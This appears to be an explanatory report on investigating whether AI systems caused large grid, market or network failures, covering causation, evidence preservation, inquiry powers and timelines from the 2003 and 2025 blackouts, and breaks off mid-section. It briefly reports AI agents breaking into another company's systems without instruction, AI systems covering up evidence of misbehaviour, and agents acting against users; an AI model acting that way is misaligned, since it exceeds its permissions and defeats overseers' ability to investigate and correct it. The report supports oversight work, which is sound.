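# How to determine whether an AI system caused a large infrastructure failure

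## What an investigation has to establish

After a large failure of a power grid, a financial market or a communications network, a public body usually opens an inquiry. Investigators collect records, work out the sequence of events, and publish a finding on the causes. For decades the possible causes were broken equipment, bad weather, human error, sabotage and faulty software, and now they also include AI systems. An AI system is software built on a trained model, with outputs that influence decisions or act on other systems. A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running commands or sending orders, with little step-by-step human direction.

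AI systems are already used in infrastructure. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the increasing use of AI to manage public utilities. In finance, Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* describes members of the US Congress pressing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, for its view of AI agents that trade through retail brokerages.

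Up to three organisations are involved with the AI system. The developer trained the model or supplies it. The deployer put the system to use and gave it its permissions. The infrastructure operator runs the grid, market or network that failed. A utility that buys and installs a forecasting model is both the deployer and the infrastructure operator, and the developer may be a company on another continent.

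### Four questions inside one

An investigation has to establish whether an AI system acted at all, which system it was and who ran it, whether its action made a difference to the failure, and why it acted as it did. Evidence that settles one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

To establish that an AI system acted, investigators need records of a command, order or change that they can trace to a model's output. It is not enough to show that the system was in use when the failure happened. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended an AI planning tool called SMART to all 22 of its en route regions three days before it halted departures across the United States in November 2026. The timing was a fair reason to ask whether SMART was involved, but it was not evidence that SMART had done anything. Officials said the tool had no connection with the stoppage, according to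 Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026).

Attribution means establishing which system acted and which person or organisation ran it. Identifying the model is not enough, because thousands of deployers may run the same model with different instructions and permissions. For example, a burst of sell orders could come from a broker's agent, a customer's agent, or an intruder with stolen credentials, and all three could be using the same model.

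An investigation also has to establish whether the AI system's action made a difference, because a system can send a wrong command ten seconds before a blackout that would have happened anyway. Even proof that an agent opened a circuit breaker and that the open breaker brought down the line does not explain why the agent opened it. The deployer's instructions may have been careless, a sensor may have supplied false readings, an outsider may have planted misleading text in the agent's inputs, or training may have given the model an undesirable tendency. The infrastructure operator needs to know which explanation is correct because each calls for a different repair by a different party.

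### Five kinds of involvement

An AI system can enter the story of a failure in several ways, and the records that matter differ from one to the next.

1. It acts directly on the infrastructure: an agent on call for a network restarts the wrong servers during a fault and spreads the outage.
2. It sits inside a control or trading system: a demand forecast comes out far too low, and the scheduling program that relies on it starts too few power plants.
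3. It writes or approves a change that later fails: a coding agent drafts a router configuration, a reviewer passes it, and three weeks later it floods the network.
4. An attacker uses it: a criminal group has an agent find and exploit a hole in a bank's payment system.
5. It only creates the conditions: AI tools uncover security flaws by the thousand, engineers hurry out the repairs, and one of the repairs breaks something.

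An AI system can cause a failure through direct action, the route most people picture, even if it did not start the trouble. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which companies let agents respond first to faults in their computer systems and make repairs unsupervised. When a fault occurs that the agents cannot handle, they try to fix it, make it worse and keep trying, and the engineers who come in late may have to work against them. An investigator of that outage would have to separate the original fault from the attempted repairs in the same logs.

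A model inside a larger control system is easy to overlook because it may never issue a command, only a number that other software uses along with many others. An AI system that changes code may have finished its work weeks before anything broke, so investigators depend on a provenance record, which shows where a piece of code came from and what has changed it since. They may also find few people able to help them. Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, says in eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) that companies are replacing some of the staff who maintain such systems with AI, and that fewer and fewer people understand what the code is doing.

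The categories can overlap. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems without any human telling them to. This was both a cyberattack and an AI system acting directly, so there was no human attacker to look for.

In the last and loosest kind, no output of an AI system acts directly on the thing that fails. For example, the power demand of AI data centres can leave a grid with less margin for an ordinary fault. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently AI-generated, briefly pushed US share prices down, but traders and their programs did the selling. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the software executive Amit Shah on rushed repairs. He says that the AI tool finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else breaks when someone fixes it, and that the person who approves the repair does not see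 the systems it affects. One could defend saying that AI caused such an outage or that it had nothing to do with it, depending on what "cause" means.

### What counts as a cause

A but-for cause is an event without which the failure would not have happened. A contributing cause is one of several that helped bring about the failure or made it worse. A probable cause is a US accident investigation's formal finding of what most likely caused the accident. The rules of the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB (2022), allow for "one or more" probable causes.

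Suppose a payment network can carry 1,000 messages a second and normally carries 700. A badly installed router starts sending 400 junk messages a second. An AI agent that monitors the network responds to the delays by sending 200 test messages a second. Traffic now exceeds capacity, so messages queue up and payments arrive late. After an hour, engineers switch off both the router and the agent, and the network uses its spare capacity of 300 messages a second to clear the queue.

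| | Router fault alone | Router fault plus agent |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic per second | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Queue after one hour | 360,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Time to clear the queue | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |

The agent was not a but-for cause of the outage, because without it traffic would still have been 1,100, above the limit. It was a contributing cause, because it tripled the queue and added forty minutes to the outage. An accident board would likely name the router installation as the probable cause and list the agent's test messages as a contributing one. Yet a bank whose payment missed its deadline during those last forty minutes could correctly say that the payment would have gone through on time without the agent. The outage and its last forty minutes are different events with different but-for causes, so investigators have to state exactly which event their finding explains.

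Now let the router send 200 junk messages a second instead of 400. With the agent's 200 the total comes to 1,100, and without either one the network copes. Both have become but-for causes, although the agent behaved exactly as before. The verdict on the AI system has turned on a measurement of a router. (If each alone would have overloaded the network, the but-for test would clear them both, which is one reason more formal tests of causation exist.)

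International aviation practice draws the line slightly differently. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the airline pilots' federation, quotes the definitions in Annex 13, the global rules for air accident inquiries. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. "Less likely" is a broad standard that even the fifth kind of involvement can meet, since a company with fewer AI-found flaws to patch that week would have had a lower risk of a bad patch.

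Inquiries into large failures seldom find a single cause. Continental Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, found no single root cause. That morning, operators had damped swings in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage, a normal side effect. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and voltage support from conventional plants was not effective. Operators had to manually switch the devices that lower voltage. At 12:32 they had about 58 percent of that capacity connected and no time to add the rest. Generators then began to disconnect to prevent damage, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. The three largest losses removed about 2,000 megawatts in twenty seconds. Several of these factors may each have been a but-for cause. If an AI system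 had been running some of the plants, it would most likely have appeared as one more contributing factor.

### Cause is not blame

Finding a cause under any of these definitions does not establish who was at fault. *Report on Agenda Item 1.4*, from a 2008 meeting at ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, records agreement on a definition under which naming a cause "does not imply the assignment of fault". The NTSB's rules describe its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties. A manufacturer or airline may lend the board technical staff, but not lawyers or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. ENTSO-E's panel likewise left liability to the authorities of the countries concerned.

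An investigation should establish cause separately from liability, partly because engineers talk more freely when the person taking notes is not building a case against them. The two questions are also logically distinct, because an engineer who followed a sound procedure can cause an outage without being to blame for it. Liability also depends on what duty a party owed, what it could have foreseen, what it had promised by contract, and sometimes what a person intended.

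An investigation can establish that an AI agent caused a failure without establishing who is liable. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks how regulators could respond if something like the case of the OpenAI agents happened in the securities markets. Some financial offences require scienter, meaning that the accused knew of the wrongdoing or intended it. Hall asks whether anything can substitute for that state of mind if no person is behind the act. An investigator could settle the causal question by tracing every order to one agent, and a prosecutor might still have nobody to charge. But showing that the AI caused the failure does not excuse the deployer who gave the agent its permissions, because courts hold people and organisations liable, not software.

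### Why ordinary software is easier

When a conventional program fails, investigators can usually find the line that caused the damage, read the rule it contains, and show that the same input produces the same error every time. Each of these steps is less reliable when they investigate an AI system.

A trained model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from instructions written line by line, and no single number holds a rule such as "sell when the price falls". Hochstein adds that better models will not necessarily be easier to reason about. People are also complex, but colleagues can predict one another fairly well. The agents in the OpenAI incident, by contrast, pursued their goals by exploiting unknown security flaws, which no reasonable employee would have done. So an investigator cannot safely rule out an action just because it would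 have made no sense.

Outputs also vary from run to run. Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, and even with this randomness turned off, small rounding differences between computers can change the result. If investigators replay the incident by running the same model version on the recorded inputs, a harmful action in one replay shows only that the action was possible. Failing to reproduce the action does not clear the system either. If an agent takes a harmful action in 2 percent of runs, there is about a 36 percent chance that fifty independent replays will not reproduce it even once (0.98 to the fiftieth power).

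The AI system may no longer exist in the form it had at the time of the failure. Developers update and retire models, and deployers change instructions and tools, often within weeks. A model available in March may differ from the one that ran under the same name in January.

Finally, the key records often belong to companies other than the infrastructure operator. Air crash investigators can usually recover the flight recorder from the wreckage. When an outage involves an AI agent, the operator can show which commands arrived, but the deployer may hold the agent's instructions and permissions, and the developer may have the only copy of the model and the server logs. An inquiry with authority over the operator may have none over the developer.

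### Official findings to date

As of early December 2026, no official inquiry appears to have named an AI system as the cause of a large grid, market or communications failure. ENTSO-E's panel did not include one among the factors it presented for the Iberian blackout. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA blamed the November ground stop on the bad installation of a router on a flawed fibre line. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the US Director of National Intelligence as attributing the wider run of outages that month to "maintenance and technical changes". These were statements to Congress, not the findings of a completed inquiry.

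Ordinary software, by contrast, has appeared in official findings for years. The US–Canadian task force on the blackout of August 2003 listed failed alarm software in an Ohio control room among the causes. In the flash crash of May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The two US market regulators that examined it described an automated program that sold futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. That program followed a fixed rule, so it does not meet the definition of an AI system.

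The lack of a finding that AI systems played a part is only weak evidence that they didn't. It is weakest for communications, because US carriers file their outage reports with the telecoms regulator confidentially. Inquiries are also slow, and agents with wide permissions are recent. The Iberian report came out almost eleven months after the blackout. The closest thing to an official attribution so far concerns the fifth kind of involvement. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the November outages at several banks and at the National Security Agency. The teams applying such patches were rushing to close flaws that AI models had helped to find.

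## Securing the evidence and the power to demand it

A formal inquiry can take a year, as the Iberian one nearly did, but some evidence about an AI system lasts only minutes. Engineers at the infrastructure operator are usually best placed to save it, but they are busy restoring service and have no authority over the deployer or the developer. Investigators therefore have to copy records before they are lost, and need the legal power to make whoever holds the records hand them over.

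### What disappears first

The standard rule in computer forensics is to spend the first hours collecting the shortest-lived records. For an AI agent, these are its working memory (the text and notes the model was acting on) and the temporary machine it ran on, which cloud services create for a single task and delete when the task ends. The lifetimes below are typical but vary considerably between companies.

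| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory and temporary machine | Deployer or its cloud provider | Minutes to hours |
| Network captures (copies of the traffic itself) | Infrastructure operator, telecoms carriers | Hours to days, because they fill disks quickly |
| Relay records (from the devices that trip circuit breakers) | Grid operators, power plant owners | Days to weeks |
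| Prompts and tool calls (the agent's instructions and the commands it issued) | Deployer, sometimes also the developer | Often 30 days or less at the developer |
| Exact model version and settings | Developer | Until the next update or retirement |
| Order books (the buy and sell orders waiting on an exchange) | Exchanges and brokers | Years |

Saving this evidence competes with restoring service. The quickest way to fix a faulty server is often to restart it, which wipes its memory. Restoring a city's power will take priority over preserving a log, but engineers can often take a snapshot (a full copy of a machine's disk and sometimes its memory) within minutes and then start a replacement.

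If an agent is still running, engineers should pause its machine rather than shut it down, and cancel its passwords and access keys before anyone copies the evidence, because an agent allowed to repair servers may well be allowed to delete their logs. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

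Next, investigators write to the deployer, the developer and the cloud provider, asking each to suspend automatic deletion. The letters should name the account, the model and the hours in question, because a developer with millions of customers cannot preserve everything. Whoever copies a file also records who made the copy, when, and what the machine's clock showed. They also compute the file's hash, a short string that changes if one character of the file changes. Years later, another investigator can recompute the hash to check that the copy has not changed.

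Securing the evidence cannot wait until somebody suspects an AI system. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or one every twelve seconds. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. A network capture of that first behaviour, if kept for only three days, would have been deleted by then.

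### The voice recorder on Alaska Airlines flight 1282

Aviation has longer experience of losing evidence this way. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the latest two hours of sound, went on recording on the ground. Nobody pulled its circuit breaker during what Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called "a very chaotic event". A maintenance team went to fetch the recorder at about the two-hour mark, but by then it had recorded over the blowout, according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024).

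The NTSB had already urged the FAA in 2018 to require 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new airplanes and on existing ones that must carry both a voice and a flight data recorder, according to its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The FAA's final rule came eight years later. *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum recording time from 2 hours to 25 on newly built aircraft. It covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, and FAA guidance extends it to certain other aircraft built from February 2027. Congress set a separate 2030 deadline for airliners already in service.

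The NTSB found the cause without the missing audio. Investigators worked out from marks on the metal that four bolts were absent before the panel moved. Boeing workers had opened the panel at the factory months earlier, and nobody had put the bolts back. Boeing had no record of who did the work, and its security cameras had also overwritten their footage. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-25-04* (2025) attributed the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. The missing audio would mainly have provided evidence of how the crew communicated and coped.

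Missing records would probably hamper an investigation of an AI agent more than one of a mechanical failure, because software leaves no damaged parts to examine. If the log of the agent's inputs and commands is gone, there may be no other evidence.

### How air accident investigators get their evidence

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes opens the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, may each send an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or airline. This gives a small country access to foreign expertise. No comparable treaty exists for AI. If a model from a Californian developer helped cause a blackout in Portugal, the Portuguese authorities would have no standing arrangement for bringing in the developer's engineers.

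The investigator in charge takes control of the wreckage and the recorders. US rules require the airline to preserve both, along with all its relevant records, until the NTSB takes custody. The board can also enter property and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify. Most cooperation is formally voluntary, but everyone involved knows the board can compel them.

Annex 13 also requires the investigating authority to be independent of the aviation regulator. The NTSB left the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, in 1975. Independence matters because the regulator's decisions may be among the causes. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB listed the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing as a contributing factor, a finding the FAA could hardly have made credibly about itself.

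The NTSB gets much of its technical knowledge through its party system, in which manufacturers and airlines lend it staff. Unions and others can also send specialists, and the FAA takes part by right. These people join groups led by NTSB investigators, each covering a subject such as engines or the aircraft's structure. They examine parts, attend tests and check the group's factual notes for errors, and they may not share what they learn outside the investigation. The board's staff then do the analysis without them, though each party may submit proposed findings.

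Two further protections are meant to keep people candid. Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements to the investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future inquiries. In the United States, the NTSB may not release cockpit audio and publishes only a transcript of the relevant parts. US law also bars litigants from using the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a suit for damages. But investigators' factual reports are admissible, so a bereaved family can use the measurements but must prove the cause with its own experts.

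Both protections would matter to an AI developer deciding whether to hand over an agent's transcripts. The developer could still be held liable, because a court can order production of the same transcripts in other ways. The bar only stops a plaintiff from using the official conclusions that the developer's cooperation helped the inquiry reach.

### When the parties have a stake in the result

Critics of the party system point out that victims often go on to sue the companies that helped collect the evidence. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, raised this conflict of interest in a 1999 review of the NTSB and recommended that the board draw more on outside experts. Even without lying, a manufacturer's engineer may do harm by steering a group towards one test and away from another, or by learning early what evidence the company's lawyers will face.

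The usual argument for letting manufacturers and unions take part in a crash investigation is that nobody else knows the aircraft so well, and that the parties check one another because their interests conflict. After USAir flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, for example, Boeing argued that the evidence pointed to the pilots' use of the rudder, while the pilots' union argued for a mechanical fault. After more than four years, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the rudder had most likely moved the opposite way to the pilots' command because a valve jammed. The board can also punish a party, as it did in June 2024 when it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information in the Alaska Airlines case after the company discussed unreleased details with reporters.

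This reply is stronger when the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator are separate companies, because each has a reason to challenge the others' account. The developer will scrutinize the permissions the deployer gave, while the deployer will look for faults in the model. That check is missing when one company trained the model, ran it and holds the logs, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. An inquiry then needs outside specialists who can test the company's account.

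### Which powers reach an AI system

The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the NTSB, to review digital failures. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) seated its first members in February 2022 under an executive order. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes the board's three completed reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ hacking group and an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025, DHS dismissed the members, citing cost, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of US telecoms networks. It has not announced replacements.

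Even at full strength, the board would have struggled with an AI case. It had no subpoena power, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA could assign it an incident. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the board into law and given it limited power to compel evidence, but Congress did not pass it. The board's remit covered damaging events that involved no hacker, but all three of its reviews concerned security. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that the old design had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

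Hanson reports that after the outages of November 2026, the affected organisations mostly investigated themselves. Microsoft wrote its own account, and the FAA examined its ground stop together with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing the router.

Sector regulators have stronger powers within their sectors. The Securities and Exchange Commission can inspect the books of brokers and exchanges. Once it opens a formal investigation, it can subpoena anyone, including a model developer it does not regulate. But it normally does so to investigate possible breaches of securities law, so this power is poorly suited to a crash in which every participant obeyed the rules. In energy, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can subpoena records and witnesses. NERC, the organisation that writes and enforces North American grid reliability standards, can demand data from the owners, operators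 and users of the high-voltage grid, but not from a company that only supplied a forecasting model.

An energy investigator who wants the model's records would probably begin with the utility and its contract with the supplier. If the contract gives the utility no right to the logs, the investigator has to rely on the supplier to hand them over voluntarily or ask the regulator for a subpoena, and either option takes days.

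Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself, through technical interfaces or source code, with the help of outside experts. Congress has given the Commission's US counterparts no similar powers. However, the EU powers are meant for checking compliance with the AI Act, which does not establish an inquiry into why a grid failed.

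### Duties to report, and their deadlines

Investigators can use their power to demand records only once they know there is something to investigate. Legislators have tried to make sure they find out by requiring incidents to be reported.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; otherwise 15 | Little practical effect while the high-risk rules are delayed |
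| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Office within the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act fits infrastructure best. AI systems that serve as safety components in running electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure count as high-risk, and the provider, roughly the developer, must report serious incidents involving them. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Such evidence-preservation rules are unusual in AI laws. The duty was due to start in August 2026,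 but the EU's Council and Parliament backed postponing the rules for this class of system to December 2027. Even when it applies, the general duty to report starts only once the provider has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, which is often the point in dispute.

SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A blackout could disrupt millions of people's lives without meeting this definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that Californian officials judged the Hugging Face incident to fall below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU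 rules don't require an independent investigation.

US federal policy was still changing in late 2026. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force then said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. NIST, the US standards agency, and two security agencies published practices for responding to incidents, but these are voluntary.

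Several bills would go further. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes one that would require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records. Another would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, according to an announcement carried by Capitol Releases. Eleven AI bills, including one with incident-reporting duties, cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

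Evidence can be lost before these deadlines pass. A report made after 72 hours is too late to save the temporary machine and perhaps the network captures. After 15 days, half of a 30-day log is gone if it is deleted day by day. GovAI's brief therefore asks legislators to specify what data developers must preserve, and to include near misses and incidents during testing and internal use. It also suggests trying safe harbours, which would shield companies that report early and candidly.

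### Proposals for independent investigators

METR called in July 2026 for AI companies to log serious agent incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's account of its proposal lists the access that investigators would need:

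- to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data, for example to count how often similar behaviour occurred during training.

For the deepest inquiries, METR would add ablation tests, in which the developer trains a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour goes away. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts sooner. An infrastructure inquiry would need much less than the full list to establish that an agent sent a command, but the list is suited to finding out why the agent sent it.

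Everything in METR's proposal depends on the developer's consent. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face agents worked under terms that OpenAI set, and a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for the law to guarantee "NTSB-level access". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an investigative safety board for AI in 2024, before the incident, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts renewed the call in September 2026. That month Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for an independent board with subpoena power. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says the board would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies. In November Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a National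 Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

The choice between an independent board and one inside CISA matters because CISA advises infrastructure operators on security, so its advice could be among the causes of a failure, and because the administration emptied the last board by dismissing its members. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects to any regulator under White House control and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing. Auditors can tell whether a company followed its procedures, but they are less useful right after a blackout, when someone has to compel three companies to produce their logs.

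Developers have their own reasons to resist sharing evidence. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are among their most valuable secrets, and a copy on a government server could also be stolen. Most of METR's list does not require a copy, though, because investigators could run the model on the developer's machines under supervision and take away only the results. Publishing the findings is a harder problem. A full account of how an agent got into a control network could help the next attacker, whereas a report on a cracked wing does not help anyone crash another aircraft. A board would have to delay or withhold some details, and the public would have to accept part of its reasoning without being able to check it.

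A new board would also need funding. The NTSB spends about $140 million a year, and the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, spends roughly a tenth of that. The NTSB's annual spending equals about $11,000 for each of the 12,462 flights that airlines cancelled after the November ground stop, although the FAA says the stoppage did not directly cause all of them. A more serious worry is that the new board might have too few cases to keep good specialists, since no official inquiry has yet blamed an AI system for a large infrastructure failure. METR's 44 incidents suggest that it would have plenty of work if it also investigated near misses.

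## Reconstructing the order of events

Investigators merge the records into a single timeline before they argue about causes, because a cause has to come before its effect. If an AI agent opened a circuit breaker at 14:02 and the voltage had already collapsed at 14:01, opening the breaker did not cause the collapse. Even if the agent had acted first, that alone would prove little, since thousands of things happen before any blackout.

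Mistakes about order are especially dangerous with AI systems that monitor infrastructure. Such a system issues most of its unusual commands when something is going wrong, so its actions will cluster around the failure whether or not they caused it. If two log entries are swapped, the system's response to a fault can look like the cause of it.

### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost load at 61,800 megawatts and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The blackout began in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy.

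| Time (Eastern Daylight) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stops working, without any warning |
| 14:41 | The main server hosting the alarms fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper line does the same, at 88% |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton line does the same, at 93% |
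| 15:39 to 16:05 | Smaller lines around Akron overload and disconnect |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 500 generating units at 265 power plants are off |

When a line disconnects, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, so each loss in Ohio put more load on the next line. Sammis–Star disconnected without touching a tree, because its protective relay measured a very high current and a low voltage and reacted as it would to a short circuit. Relays across the region then reacted the same way. The investigators counted more than 800 events, most of them in the six minutes after 16:06.

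FirstEnergy's operators did not know they had lost their alarms. At 14:32 AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned to report that the Star–South Canton line had briefly tripped. The FirstEnergy operator, who had no alarm for it, dismissed the report. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout.

The alarms stopped 51 minutes before the first of the three lines was lost, so a flood of alarms from failing lines could not have crashed the software. Overgrown trees, not the alarm failure, caused the lines to fail, but the alarm failure deprived the operators of the information they needed to respond.

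### Merging the records

On 17 August 2003 NERC told grid operators in the affected area to keep their data for 08:00 to 17:00 on the day of the blackout, and five days later it asked for records up to 22:00. The investigators collected more than 10,000 files. Most of the equipment had time-stamped its records, but many of the clocks did not follow the national standard. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) describes how separate teams each built a sequence for one region, working with engineers who knew the local equipment. A database then helped them reconcile conflicting time stamps. The first public timeline came out on 12 September, four weeks after the blackout, and deliberately left out causes.

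Some clocks were wrong by much more than a few seconds. According to the endnotes to the task force's report, the times on some phone recordings from MISO, the organisation overseeing reliability for FirstEnergy's part of the grid, had to be corrected by 53 minutes. One conversation recorded as 14:43 actually took place at 15:36, four minutes after the Hanna–Juniper line failed. Anyone who trusted the recorded time would have placed the conversation 49 minutes before the failure, and might have concluded that MISO foresaw the trouble.

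People's own notes need similar care. A FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later, after looking back to the last alarm received. An entry written at 14:14 would suggest that the control room knew about the loss from the start. The investigators found no sign that the operator mentioned the problem to anyone at the time.

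To correct a recorder's clock, investigators look for an event that another recorder also captured. If two control rooms taped the same phone call, the difference between the times they recorded for it shows how far apart their clocks were. On a grid, a short circuit causes a voltage dip that recorders 300 kilometres apart register within a millisecond or so of each other, so an engineer can shift one recording until the dips line up.

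Investigators can also use computer messages to estimate how far apart two clocks are, because a message cannot arrive before it is sent. Suppose an agent's log shows a command leaving at 10 milliseconds past the second, and a substation's log shows it arriving at 4 milliseconds past the same second. The agent's clock must be at least 6 milliseconds ahead of the substation's. If the substation's reply left at 5 milliseconds by its own clock and arrived at 25 by the agent's, the agent's clock is at most 20 milliseconds ahead. The range narrows with many such exchanges.

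Physical evidence can confirm a timeline entry based on electronic records. Relay data for the Harding–Chamberlin line had the pattern of a short circuit through a tree and showed roughly where along the line it had happened. A field team went there and found the remains of a tree with burn marks almost 11 metres up. The investigators also checked the line's records back to 2001 for earlier tree contacts that could have left the marks, and found none.

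### Finding the fault in the alarm software

The timeline showed when the alarms stopped, to the minute, but not why. A computer worm called Blaster had begun spreading three days before the blackout, and many people suspected a connection. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how GE Energy, which made the control-room software, investigated. The software did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it, but at first the company did not rule out an indirect effect.

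About half a dozen GE employees, working with the utility and outside consultants, went through roughly a million lines of code. They reproduced the crash in a laboratory only after slowing the program with artificial delays while feeding it alarms. About eight weeks after the blackout, they identified a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program act in a particular order. Two processes had gained permission to write to the same data at the same time and corrupted it, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. Unprocessed events then piled up until the server failed. The error could occur only within a span of milliseconds, and GE said that customers had run the software for over three million hours without encountering it.

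Even with the fault and the order of events established, the parties disagreed about the cause. In February, GE (2004) objected to reports that its software had caused the blackout, arguing that operators at monitoring points still had access to accurate information. The objection has some merit. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, almost an hour before the cascade, but did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working again, and they were not. In the terms used earlier, the software fault was a contributing cause, and the task force placed most of the responsibility on FirstEnergy.

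### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The European inquiry into the blackout in Spain and Portugal published its account of events before its account of causes. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) announced a factual report in October 2025 that covered the state of the grid, the sequence of events and the restoration. The findings on causes followed in March 2026. By then the panel had 49 members, and the experts who chaired it came from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected (ENTSO-E, 2026).

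The factual report starts its sequence at 09:00, three and a half hours before the collapse. Voltages became more variable during the morning, and the power swings that operators had to damp came in two episodes shortly after noon. From 12:32 the voltage in southern Spain rose steadily, and the large losses followed:

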